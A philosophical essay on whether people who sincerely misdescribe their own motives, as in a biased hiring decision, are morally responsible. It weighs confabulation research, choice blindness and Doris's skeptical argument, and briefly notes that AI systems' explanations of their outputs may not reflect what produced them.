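# Moral responsibility for agents who misdescribe their own motives

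## What has to be judged, and the terms for it

Moral responsibility is, roughly, what makes it appropriate to praise or blame someone for what they did. Judgments about it usually rely on the person's motive, and the obvious way to learn that motive is to ask. But people can sincerely explain their own acts or attitudes in ways that are false or unsupported by evidence, which psychologists and philosophers call confabulation. A similar difficulty arises with AI systems, which can give fluent explanations of their own outputs that may not match the process that produced them.

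Suppose a manager has to choose between a man and a woman for a job. The man has the better education and the woman has more experience. The manager picks the man and, when a colleague asks why, sincerely cites the man's education. But if the credentials had been reversed, the manager would still have picked the man, and would have cited his experience just as sincerely.

The manager is invented, but research has found people doing the same thing. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of people whose choices followed a candidate's gender or race, and who justified those choices by inflating the value of whatever qualifications the preferred candidate had. This made them look unbiased to others and to themselves. According to Bias Interrupters' *Identifying Bias in Hiring Guide* (2022), people tended to choose the man, citing his experience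 when he had more experience and his education when he had more education.

So the manager isn't lying, and everything the manager says about the candidates is true, including that the man has the better degree. But the manager is wrong that the degree was the reason for the decision. Anyone who wants to blame the manager or demand redress has to decide how to judge a person who acted from one motive and honestly believes it was another.

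### What "the reason" can mean

"The reason" for an act can mean any of three things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes. A normative reason favors an act. A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which someone acts. An explanatory reason explains why the act happened, whether or not it favored the act or figured in the agent's thinking. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. She is innocent, and infidelity wouldn't favor killing her anyway, so no normative reason favors the killing. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and his belief in it explains the murder.

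In the hiring case, the man's education is a real reason to choose him, though it may not outweigh the woman's experience. The manager also thinks it justifies the choice. This overlap between what justifies the choice and what the manager thinks justifies it is why the manager's account sounds so reasonable to everyone, including the manager. But the man's education doesn't explain why he got the job. He would have got it without the education, because the manager preferred a man.

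A person can have a good reason for doing something but do it for a different reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who vacuums early in the morning, knowing both that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbor. Perhaps only one of these considerations moves the person. The stated motive is the reason the agent gives for the act. The operative motive is the consideration or influence that actually moved the agent. The definition includes influences because a man's sex can affect a manager's decision to hire him without the manager ever treating it as a point in his favor.

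On a more charitable reading, perhaps the manager really did choose on education, and the preference for a man had its effect earlier, by settling how much education should count. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, imagines a similar case in which a shopper, Sylvia, picks the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings because she believes it is the brightest. Sylvia is wrong about the stockings but right about why she chose them, even if the pair's position produced her belief. On this reading, the manager's explanation is true but incomplete, since the manager would have given the extra weight to experience instead if the man had been the more experienced candidate. It isn't clear that the difference between the readings matters much for blame, because on either one the man's sex settled the outcome and the manager didn't know it.

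The question "Why did you choose him?" is also ambiguous. It can be a request for the cause of the choice or for reasons in its favor, and Swati, another of Bortolotti's shoppers, hears only the second. If the manager hears it that way too, "his education" may be a good answer, though not one about the operative motive. An investigator should make sure that the manager understood the question before concluding that the manager confabulated.

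### Confabulation and its neighbors

On Bortolotti's account, people confabulate about a choice when they are unaware of some of its key causes but make an ill-grounded claim about those causes anyway. They often form other unsupported beliefs in the process. She describes a company director who hires Tim over Arya and says that Tim was more confident and more experienced, though the two were equal in both respects. Anyone who reads the two résumés can see that the claim about experience is false. The manager in the hiring case is harder to catch, because the manager's claims about the candidates hold up when checked.

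A confabulation can be true, since someone might guess at their own motive without evidence and happen to be right. Murray and Finocchiaro, in *These Confabulations Are Guaranteed to Improve Your Marriage!*, hold that a report is a confabulation because it lacks justification, whether or not it is true. They also set out an influential definition by the philosopher William Hirstein, which includes the condition that the speaker *should* know that the claim is ill-grounded. Hirstein uses "should" only in the sense in which a working car should move down the road, so meeting his definition doesn't by itself make anyone blameworthy.

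Of the related concepts, lying is the easiest to distinguish from sincerely misdescribing your motives. On the standard philosophical definition, you lie if you say something you believe to be false with the intent to deceive. *Lying and Deception* states this definition before turning to disputes about it. The encyclopedia entry on reasons describes a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she tells Parliament that she did it for children's health, she is lying about her motive, even if the tax does reduce childhood obesity. The hiring manager believes the explanation, so it isn't a lie.

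Self-deception is closer to confabulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), almost everything about it is disputed, but at minimum some motivation or emotion leads a person to hold a false belief against the evidence, and the person may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, gives the example of a businesswoman who sees signs that her business will fail, maintains that things are picking up, and takes out a loan. She resists evidence she has, whereas a confabulator may lack the evidence. The border is not sharp, though. Bortolotti also considers a director who learns at a training workshop about implicit bias (bias that affects people's judgments without their noticing) and refuses to accept that it applies to her, because she thinks of herself as an egalitarian. She goes on offering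 the same sincere explanations as before. We could fairly call that confabulation or suspect self-deception, and the difference could matter a good deal to how much ignorance excuses her.

Rationalization means making an act look justified by reasons that did not produce it, whether or not the agent believes they did. It overlaps with confabulation, but Jefferson (2018), in *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality*, gives examples of each without the other. Someone walks past a beggar in freezing rain and later says they didn't stop because they were cold and their wallet was hard to reach, but that this was right anyway because he would only have spent the money on drugs. That person is rationalizing but is correct about their own motive. Someone else refuses a friend a loan out of worry about their own finances, but in a self-critical mood blames envy. That is a confabulation which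 justifies nothing. The hiring manager does both by giving an explanation that also defends the choice. Jefferson thinks this combination has the strongest effect on later conduct, because people feel pressure to act consistently with the principles they have claimed. A manager who has said that education is what counts may start to believe it as a general rule, at least until a man with less education applies.

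Usage varies. The philosopher John Doris, as Murray and Finocchiaro note, calls everyday cases like the manager's "rationalizations" and reserves "confabulation" for clinical cases. Clinical confabulation is a symptom of disorders that involve memory impairment. Bortolotti's example is Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who has been married for more than thirty years but says he has been married for four months. When asked how he then has four children, he says they were adopted, which is also untrue. Henry is as sincere as the manager, but he has lost the memories he would need to answer correctly, and nobody would reproach him for it. The manager has no such impairment, so whether to reproach him remains an open question.

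### Responsible, blamed, accountable

Most theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, think that moral responsibility has at least two conditions. The agent must have the right sort of control over the act, which force or coercion would remove, and must know certain things, such as what they are doing and which moral reasons bear on it. The manager seems to have acted freely, and knows that the choice means turning down a woman with a serious claim to the job, but doesn't know the motive behind it. A large part of what has to be settled is whether a person must know their motive to be responsible.

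Being responsible for a wrong is different from being blamed for it. The entry discusses a case from the philosophers Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas in which Randy promises to buy bourbon on his way to the office, starts thinking about a paper he is writing, and drives past the store. He never decided to break his promise, yet it seems he should apologize, which suggests that he is responsible for the lapse. His friend Al might blame him or laugh it off. Blame is a critical response to a person for a wrong, such as resentment, reproach or a changed relationship. People can withhold it from someone who deserves it or blame someone who doesn't.

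To be accountable is to be liable to others' demands for an explanation, repair or sanction. The woman who lost the job can reasonably ask the manager to explain the decision, and the company can reopen the selection, before anybody has worked out whether the manager is to blame. Some of those demands may stay reasonable even if the manager isn't to blame. *Fault and No-fault Responsibility for Implicit Prejudice* suggests that prejudice of which the person is radically unaware is, at least sometimes, "beyond blame." If so, a judge who stops after finding the manager not to blame will overlook the fact that the woman didn't get a fair hearing.

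### When motive matters

For many wrongs, motive hardly matters. Randy's friend has no bourbon, whatever Randy was thinking about when he forgot it, and a false account of why he forgot would change little. More often, motive affects how bad the act was or how badly it reflects on the agent. A Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax to improve children's health may do as much good as one who introduces it to help her husband's company, but people will think very differently of the two.

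Discrimination is the harder case, because there the motive seems to bear on whether the agent did anything wrong. A fair employer might choose a better-educated man over a more experienced woman because of his education, but not because he is a man, even though the outcome is the same. Some would say that the wrong lies in denying the woman a fair chance, and that the motive matters only as evidence that this happened. Even then, the judge needs to know the motive. The manager's sincere mistake about the motive is therefore a mistake about the fact that separates a permissible choice from a wrongful one.

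### Three views, and the order of the questions

Philosophers have offered several accounts of what makes someone responsible, and three of them bear directly on the manager.

On the reasons-responsiveness view, an agent is responsible for an act if the process that produced it could recognize and react to reasons. For the manager, the test is whether the same way of choosing would have led to a different choice given a good enough reason, such as a woman who was better on every count.

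On the quality-of-will view, an agent is responsible for the regard or disregard for others that their act shows. The manager's responsibility therefore depends on whether the choice expressed too little concern for the woman's claim to fair treatment, whatever the manager believes about that choice.

On the answerability view, people are responsible for whatever depends on their own judgment in a way that lets others properly ask them to justify it. The manager compared the two candidates, so others can properly ask for a justification of the preference for a man if that preference was part of the manager's judgment.

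Before comparing theories, a careful judge would check whether the stated motive was the real one, because if it was, there was no confabulation. If it was not, the next question is whether ignorance of one's own motive excuses people in general. If it always did, there would be little point in comparing the theories.

If it doesn't, reasons-responsiveness is the natural place to start, because it concerns a capacity, and it is hard to read disregard into the act of someone who couldn't have responded to reasons. The manager's regard for the woman comes next. Answerability comes third because it adds the false explanation to the choice itself as something to answer for. The three verdicts may conflict, so the judge needs all of them before weighing them and deciding whether to reproach the manager, require repair, do both, or do neither.

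The same order works for AI systems, with one addition at the end. The judge has to find out whether a system's explanation of its action identifies what produced the action before relying on it. Whether the system can be responsible at all is a separate question, and the answer is much more doubtful than it is for a manager. If the system can't be responsible, somebody still has to deal with the harm, so the judge has to turn to the people who built, deployed or relied on the system.

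## Checking whether the stated motive was the real one

To detect a false self-description, we can change one factor while holding everything else fixed, then compare the effect on what people do with what they say moved them. The manager in the hiring case says that education decided the choice, but moving the better degree from the man's file to the woman's would not have changed the result. We know this because the case is invented. A judge in a real case sees one choice between two particular people and has to get the comparison from somewhere else.

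Psychologists usually check whether a stated motive was the real one by studying many people at once. They randomly assign each person to one version of a situation, so that on average the groups differ only in the factor the experimenters changed. If one group picks a particular candidate more often, the factor made the difference for some of its members, whatever they say about it.

### Stockings, detergents and job applicants

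The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 passersby took part in what they thought was a consumer survey and said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered, which makes them real counterparts of Bortolotti's Sylvia.

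In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, some of which would bring a particular answer to mind later. For instance, learning "ocean-moon" might make a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide."

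People also made the opposite mistake. Students read a passage from a John Updike novel, either with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage, yet 86% of those who read the description said it increased the passage's impact.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people who are asked why they did something report what they judge would plausibly cause such an act, rather than consulting a memory of the process. Someone might say they preferred a stocking for its knit but not for its place on the table, because only the knit sounds like a reason to prefer it. On this account, the hiring manager would say "his education" whether or not it was true, because education is a plausible reason to hire someone.

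Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the idea by having women read a long file on an applicant for a counseling job at a crisis center. The experimenters varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, or said she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant's intelligence, flexibility and sympathy for clients, and how much they liked her. They then said how much each factor had influenced each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such factors would influence someone.

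The readers' reports about intelligence correlated .94 with the factors' true effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship, and the outsiders' guesses correlated .98. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports were almost useless (−.31 for liking, .14 for sympathy and .11 for flexibility), and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even an accurate report isn't evidence of self-knowledge if a stranger could have made it.

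These results support only a limited conclusion. Each correlation compares group averages across only five factors, so one odd value could change it a lot. Averages also can't show whether any particular reader knew what had influenced her. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they predicted the actual effects no better than their participants did. They accept that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticizes their review of earlier research as selective and concludes that their data do not survive an analysis of demand characteristics, the cues from which participants can infer what an experimenter expects.

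Later evidence has weakened the general claim that people have little insight into their own choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had each participant make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. The options varied on nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared the answers with the weights that best fitted the choices. The correlation averaged .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in a study of films. Participants also passed the test of self-knowledge that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, because they estimated their own weights more accurately than other people who saw all their choices and earned a bonus for accuracy.

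The result gives little support to the hiring manager's explanation. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. The attributes were in plain view, and nobody minds admitting that they care about a good kitchen. The manager, by contrast, would never list the actual influence as a consideration. Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured reliably predicted who would be accurate, including questionnaires on how well people thought they understood themselves. So a judge can learn very little from the manager's confidence about whether the explanation is accurate.

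### Explaining a choice you didn't make

Choice blindness experiments change the outcome of a choice after the person has made it. In the first, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces and then explain the choice with the photograph in front of them. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), participants reported the switch in only 13% of those trials, and in most of the others they gave reasons for a choice they had never made. In a 2012 version that used moral attitudes instead of faces, some people defended the opposite of a view they had stated moments before.

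Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that researchers have since replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains. The size of the effect varies a lot. The 60 participants in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* detected 34% of switches between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, 88 people caught about 40% of the changes researchers made to their answers. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found that only about 10% of adolescents objected at the time, but more than half said afterwards that they had noticed.

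That last gap suggests that some people notice and keep quiet. Grassi and colleagues tested this with 64 people by measuring their pupils, which tend to widen with surprise. The pupils widened on switched trials whether or not the participant said anything, and the researchers conclude that participants often detect the switch without reporting it. A wider pupil doesn't prove that someone consciously noticed, and one of the comparisons had data from only 11 people. But if the researchers are right, many of these participants knew the photograph was wrong and explained it anyway, perhaps out of politeness, rather than confabulating.

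Even if every participant was sincere, choice blindness mainly shows that people can fluently give reasons for choices they didn't make. This doesn't imply that the reasons they give for their actual choices are false.

### Criteria that follow the candidate

The hiring studies are closer to the manager's situation, because both the choices and the credentials in them are real. *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) reports three studies that found the same kind of shift as those by Norton, Vandello and Darley. In one, participants considered applicants for police chief who were either streetwise or formally educated. They judged the applicants' strengths accurately, but changed their view of what the job required to match whatever strengths an applicant of the preferred sex had. When participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

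If the manager did the same, the bias is in the standard, where checking the claims about the candidates won't find it.

Both papers report the same effect in several of their own studies, which is weaker support than an independent replication. They are also about twenty years old, and people may judge women who apply for such jobs differently now. They are good evidence that criteria can shift in this way, but a poor guide to how often this happens in any particular office today.

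### Why group evidence doesn't identify the person

Even a perfect experiment can show that a factor influenced a group without showing which members it influenced. Suppose 100 evaluators see a file with no name on it, and 50 of them pick it. Another 100, assigned at random, see the same file under a man's name, and 65 pick it. All 65 say that the name had nothing to do with it. These results don't give the exact probability that the name was decisive for any one of them, meaning that they would have passed over the file without it.

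The smallest possible answer is 15 out of 65, because the name produced 15 extra picks. Ignoring chance differences between the two groups, the range of possible answers comes from two steps.

1. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so about 50 of the evaluators who saw the man's name would have picked the file without it. Even if all 50 are among the 65 who did pick it, 15 are left over who picked it only because of the name. The lower bound is 15/65, or 23%.
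2. The other 50 evaluators in that group would *not* have picked the file without a name. Anyone for whom the name was decisive must be one of these 50, so it can't have been decisive for more than 50 people. The upper bound is 50/65, or 77%.

Both extremes fit the results, as the table shows for the 100 evaluators who saw the man's name.

| What the evaluator would do | Name decisive for as few as possible | Name decisive for as many as possible |
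|---|---|---|
| Pick the file with or without the name | 50 | 15 |
| Pick it only with the man's name | 15 | 50 |
| Pick it only without the name | 0 | 35 |
| Never pick it | 35 | 0 |
| **Total who pick it with the name** | **65** | **65** |
| **Total who would pick it without the name** | **50** | **50** |

The upper extreme requires 35 people to be put off by a man's name, which seems unlikely in most offices. If the name puts nobody off, the answer is exactly 23%. But the counts can't confirm that extra assumption about the evaluators.

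Of the 65 people who deny that the name decided their choice, at least 15 are wrong and at least 15 are right, but we can't tell from the experiment which ones. We also can't tell whether a given denial is more likely false than true, since the share of false denials could be above or below 50%. A judge who has only a study like this and one evaluator's denial can't conclude that the evaluator confabulated, but shouldn't treat the denial as settling the matter either.

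"Decisive" is a demanding standard, too. Someone who would have picked the file anyway may still have liked it more because of the name.

### Sandis's objection

Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, argues that psychologists like Nisbett and Wilson ask people one question but judge their answers as if they had asked another. He distinguishes the consideration a person acts on, which he calls an agential reason, from the facts that explain why that consideration appealed to them. People often know their agential reason but not why they found it appealing.

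Sandis's example is Professor Moody, whose grades depend on his moods although he believes he grades purely on merit. One day he finds an essay's passing reference to Julio Iglesias pedestrian, though on another day he might have found it imaginative. Moody is deceived about himself, but Sandis denies that the mood is his "real reason" for the grade. Moody acted on what he saw as the essay's faults, and the mood explains why he saw them. Sandis says much the same about the shoppers in the stockings study as Bortolotti says about Sylvia. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends the shoppers on similar grounds, arguing that skeptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

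In another of Sandis's cases, Frank hires Arno over Maureen because he believes that Arno types faster. Maureen is at least as fast, and Frank's false belief comes from a gender bias he doesn't know about. Sandis accepts that Frank chose Arno because of the bias, but thinks saying so is misleading if it implies that Frank wasn't acting on his belief about typing. He considers the distinction legally and morally important because it could affect whether an act counts as, say, a hate crime.

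The objection is right that you can be wrong about why something weighed with you and still be right about what you acted on. But this protects a particular explanation only if the stated reason passes a test that Sandis himself proposes. He says a stated reason is idle if the hidden factor would have produced the act no matter what the person took the reason to be. Fancy packaging doesn't make the buyer's stated reason idle, because it sells detergent by convincing people that the detergent is good, and they would stop buying it if they stopped believing that. Frank's reason plausibly passes too, since he might have chosen differently had he learned that Maureen typed just as fast.

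The hiring manager does worse. Swapping the credentials doesn't change the outcome, so by Sandis's test education looks idle.

Sandis could reply that the manager would have acted on a different consideration in the swapped case. In the actual case the manager thought the degree counted in the man's favor and hired him with that in mind. Perhaps the manager always needs *some* credential to point to. We could test this by supposing that the woman had both the better education and the longer experience. If the manager would then have chosen her, the preference for a man affected the decision through the credentials, and we can fairly say that the manager acted partly on education. If the manager would still have chosen the man and praised his "presence," the credentials made no difference. We can't tell from the facts of the hiring case which is true.

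So the objection holds in part. "His education" may truthfully describe what the manager saw in him, but it is a false answer to the woman's question of why he got the job and she didn't. The manager probably also believes that the better-educated candidate would have won either way, and that is false on any reading. An investigator should therefore ask, "Would you have chosen her if she had been the one with the better degree?" The manager is much less likely to answer this truthfully by accident than "Why him?"

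### What a judge can use for one person

The best evidence about one manager's motive is that manager's other decisions. Suppose the manager has chosen between a man and a woman 20 times, that one candidate was always better educated and the other more experienced, and that the man was the better educated in 10 of those cases. A manager who always went by education would have hired 10 men, and so would one who always went by experience. If this manager hired 19 men, citing education for some and experience for the others, neither credential explains the record. This method avoids the problem with the 65 evaluators because it compares one person's choices, but it assumes that the files were otherwise similar and that the manager's approach stayed the same.

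Most managers won't have a record that clean. Morris and colleagues controlled every attribute in the 100 choices they collected from each person, and they still describe their estimates for individuals as noisy. A few past hires would at most support a suspicion.

When the record is short, a judge can look for the closest comparison case. If the manager turned down a better-educated woman last year in favor of a more experienced man, that is direct evidence against "I go by education." Employment tribunals look for comparisons of this kind. The judge could also give the manager new files with the credentials reversed, but a manager who knows about the complaint will be on guard. With a language model, an investigator can rerun the same case with one detail changed. Having colleagues review the original files with the names removed shows whether the choice was reasonable, but not why the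 manager made it, since a fair panel can make the same choice as a biased manager. For future decisions, Uhlmann and Cohen's result suggests having managers write down their criteria before they see who the candidates are. That would reduce the bias and leave a record to check later explanations against.

The manager's response to being corrected is also evidence, but it is easy to misread. A denial is weak evidence, because a manager who had been fair would also deny being biased. An admission is not much better, because a manager who has just attended a talk on bias might confess to a bias that had no effect on this decision. When Nisbett and Wilson asked the students directly whether the word pairs had affected their answers, about a third said that they probably had. For some answers, the number of students who reported an influence was far higher than the number the researchers estimated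 had been influenced. Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment by Norman Maier, in which some people saw both a useless hint and a helpful one before solving a puzzle. They all credited the useless hint and denied that the helpful one had played any part.

A more informative test is to see what happens to the decision when its stated reason fails. Sandis cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's interviews about harmless violations of taboos, in which people offered one reason after another and rarely changed their minds when each one failed. Sandis thinks these reasons really had no influence on their judgments. Suppose the manager learns that the woman's degree is as good as the man's after all. If the manager reopens the choice, education probably influenced the decision. If the manager keeps the man and starts talking about his leadership potential, education probably wasn't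 what decided it, although some people will stand by any decision once they have announced it.

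## Deciding whether self-ignorance excuses in general

Suppose the judge finds a record like the one with 19 men in 20 hires and concludes that the man's sex decided the choice, while the manager still sincerely believes that the man's education did. Ignorance often excuses people. A host who serves a cake without knowing that it contains nuts isn't to blame for a guest's allergic reaction the way a poisoner would be. If ignorance of one's own motive worked the same way, the manager would have an excuse, and so would many other people.

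In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), the philosopher John Doris argues that a popular picture of responsibility implies that self-ignorance excuses people in general. He rejects that conclusion and uses a skeptical argument to show what is wrong with the picture.

### Doris's skeptical argument

Doris's *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* describes reflectivism as the view that people exercise agency when they act on self-conscious reflection about what to do, and that this reflection must be accurate. "Agency" here means the kind of control over one's conduct that makes moral praise or blame appropriate. For example, it makes sense to be angry at someone who pokes you with a fork, but not at a bee that stings you. For a reflectivist, if you say you did something because it was right, you exercised agency only if your judgment that it was right was among the real causes of what you did.

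Defeaters are a problem for this view. In Doris's sense, a defeater is a cause of behavior that the agent would not accept as a reason for it if they knew about the cause. For example, being listed first on a ballot may gain a candidate several percentage points, but nobody defends a vote by citing the order of the names. Ordinary temptation is different, because someone who eats a donut against their better judgment knows why they did it, and its taste is a good reason to want one.

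In the hiring case, the man's sex is a defeater if the manager would be unwilling to defend the choice by saying "he's a man," but not if the manager would be willing to. The argument therefore risks excusing the manager who believes in equality while leaving the open sexist fully responsible.

Here is the argument in numbered steps.

1. A person is morally responsible for an act only if they were accurately aware of what moved them to do it.
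2. Some acts have defeaters, and the people who perform those acts don't meet this condition.
3. For any particular act, we can't confidently rule out a defeater.
4. If we can't confidently rule out a defeater, we aren't justified in holding the person responsible.
5. So we are never justified in holding anyone responsible for any particular act.

The third step relies on the fact that experiments on groups don't show which individuals were influenced. Doris thinks this helps the skeptic, because any of the 65 evaluators who picked the file with a man's name on it might have been swayed by the name.

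In the argument, "confidently" means with moral confidence. You have moral confidence that someone is responsible if you would not have done wrong by treating them as responsible, even if new evidence later revealed a defeater. The skeptic requires this because holding people responsible brings them benefits and burdens, such as rewards and punishments, and it is unjust to give these to the wrong people. Moral confidence is a lower standard than certainty. A juror does wrong by convicting on a hunch, but not by convicting on strong evidence that later turns out to be misleading.

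The standard seems fair, but the amount of evidence needed to meet it must depend on what the judge plans to do. It would be wrong to fire the manager on a suspicion that might well be false, but not to ask the manager to explain the decision, because the request does little harm to someone who has a good excuse. Even if the skeptic is right that we can never be confident enough to punish, we may be confident enough to do milder things, so the fifth step is too sweeping.

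### The eyes above the coffee

Doris's most striking example is an office where people paid for coffee by putting money in an honor box. David Shoemaker, who reviewed the book in 2015 for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says that people contributed three times as much when the pictures near the coffee showed eyes as when they showed flowers. Those who paid more probably would not have given the pictures as their reason.

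How much pictures of eyes affect behavior is now less clear. In *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (2017), Northover, Pedersen and colleagues ran two meta-analyses and found no evidence that artificial signs of being watched make people more generous. According to The Psychologist, one combined 26 experiments with 2,700 participants and measured how much people gave, and the other combined 27 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants and measured whether they gave anything. But *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (2019) combined 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that pictures of eyes reduced antisocial behavior by 35%.

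Someone who doesn't pay at an honor box is both failing to give and taking coffee for free. Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, replies to the skeptics that the generosity meta-analysis left out the coffee-room study by design. He helped run that study, so he has a stake in the matter, but he accepts that the effect looks fragile in laboratory games and says that only replications under the right conditions could show whether it is real elsewhere. *Is the watching-eye effect a fluke?* adds that the number of people nearby when someone decides whether to donate could bias the results.

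We shouldn't rely much on the coffee room study, then. Doris says that his argument doesn't depend on any one study, because he has plenty of others. This is only partly reassuring, because if many of the studies share the same weaknesses, a long list of them is weaker evidence than it looks. But the second step needs only *some* defeaters, and the research on shifting hiring criteria makes it hard to deny that there are some.

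### Can we ever rule out a defeater?

Descartes considered a similar argument, that because our senses sometimes deceive us, perhaps they always do. As Shoemaker explains, Descartes saw that this doesn't follow. Our senses tend to deceive us in conditions we can recognize, such as when something is far away, so we can be careful then and trust them the rest of the time. Shoemaker suggests that defeaters may work in the same way. They tend to affect us when we choose out of habit or don't much care about the outcome, as with a dollar for the coffee box. When we care, we can stop and think. And sometimes what we want is obvious, as when someone orders a beignet because they have been looking forward to it all morning.

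Doris (2018), in *Collaborating agents*, his reply to commentaries on the book, seems to expect the opposite about caring. He thinks defeaters are less likely in "rigid" contexts such as driving, where signs and rules keep people on course, than in "fluid" ones such as romance, politics and careers, which people care a great deal about. Neither philosopher has the data to settle this, and the hiring experiments don't settle it because the participants thought hard about the candidates but weren't filling real jobs.

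The comparison with vision still holds in a slightly different form. In the hiring case, the warning sign is that each candidate is ahead on one count and nobody has decided which count matters more. A manager can recognize that situation in advance, just as we can tell when something is too far away to see clearly. This weakens the case for skepticism about every decision, but it also makes the manager's ignorance a little harder to excuse.

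The size of the effects matters too. Schwenkler, in *Self-Knowledge and Its Limits*, looks at a study that Doris cites of 33,412 women called Florence, Georgia, Louise or Virginia who moved to Florida, Georgia, Louisiana or Virginia. Of these, 12,991 moved to the state that resembled their name, but about 10,999 would have done so by chance. The name therefore seems to have made the difference for about 1,992 women, or 6%. As Shoemaker notes, researchers also disagree about whether names have this effect in real life at all.

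Doris answers that small effects still make a difference to someone. The correlation between regular aspirin use and a lower risk of heart attack is only .02, but aspirin saves some lives. He adds that many small influences could add up to a large one. His commentators Fowers, Anderson and Lang reply that they are just as likely to cancel out. Doris says that in that case deciding whether someone is responsible is like flipping a coin, which is enough for the skeptic's argument. But influences can add up and still be too weak to outweigh the person's own judgment, so a 50% chance that they add up isn't a 50% chance that they decide what the person does.

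Vargas (2018) shows in *Reflectivism, Skepticism, and Values* that the argument can also easily be reversed. If some rational influences affect our behavior, there may be others, and together they may be powerful. So, for all we know, any decision is shaped by many good reasons. Vargas concludes that we need to know how common defeaters are before we can say whether people are rational enough to blame.

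Doris thinks that nobody knows how common defeaters are and that the skeptic doesn't need to know. He gives the example of red-shouldered and red-tailed hawks, which are both common in parts of the United States. Red-shouldered hawks are rarer, but still common enough that you should hesitate before naming a distant bird. A defeater only has to be a "live" possibility, meaning that a substantial number of experts think it about as likely as the alternatives.

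Schwenkler's answer to this seems to me the best. Experts widely accept that unconscious influences are common, but not that they commonly overwhelm deliberation, which is the claim the skeptic needs. The third step is therefore too strong as a claim about every act, although it may well hold for choices like the manager's.

### When we know there was a defeater

In the hiring case, we know that the man's sex decided the outcome, so a defeater is present. Arguments that defeaters are rare don't help us decide what to think of the manager. We need to know whether a defeater removes responsibility.

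Vargas doubts that acts have single causes. He thinks an agent's responsibility is in danger only if *none* of the relevant causes is one the agent would recognize as a good enough reason. The manager read the man's file, saw that he could do the job, and presumably wouldn't have hired someone who couldn't, so on this account he hired the man for reasons. But the woman's complaint is that the manager chose the man *over her*. On the harsher reading of the case, only the man's sex made that difference, so the manager's reasons for thinking him qualified don't explain it.

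Two other commentators, Ward and Machery, make a similar suggestion. They say that arbitrary causes are everywhere and that Doris's theory should hold people responsible for any act that expresses at least one of their values. Doris objects that this holds too many people responsible. If someone secretly gave him a drug that made him care much more than usual about tasty food, and he ate a tray of donuts, his act would express something he values, but we wouldn't blame him. Doris prefers to look for the clearest psychological explanation of the act and ask whether the agent would defend the act by citing it. He admits that finding this explanation may come down to a "sniff test." The test is easy to apply in the hiring case, at least, because the clearest answer to "Why him and not her?" is that he is a man.

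Neil Levy, in a commentary published alongside Doris's summary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, rejects Doris's account of defeaters. Levy thinks the important question is which causes we *should* endorse, not which we would. Many automatic processes track good reasons whether or not we know about them, often because they helped our ancestors survive, and Levy counts these processes as part of our agency. Doris replies that evolution is a poor guide to good reasons. Stepchildren are more likely to be mistreated than biological children, and this tendency may be an adaptation, but that doesn't justify it. A parent who is committed to treating all their children equally but unknowingly favors some isn't acting on their own reasons.

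Levy's proposal doesn't rescue the view that the manager is responsible, because nobody should endorse hiring a man for being a man. Taken literally, it also implies that the open sexist isn't responsible, since the open sexist's reason is just as bad. It would be strange if acting on a bad reason were enough to remove responsibility. Levy may mean only that good automatic processes support agency, not that bad reasons always defeat it, which is much easier to accept.

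William Hirstein and Katrina Sifferd argue that people are responsible for mistakes they can correct. In their commentary, they describe someone who owes a friend money and comes to think the friend is too rich to need it back, when in fact the borrower wants to keep it. They think false impressions like this are fairly common, but that people are less often unable to correct them. They compare people who misread their motives to a color-blind driver, who can learn the positions of the traffic lights. They also object that courts have to judge single acts, whereas Doris thinks it often takes long observation to learn whether an act expresses a person's values.

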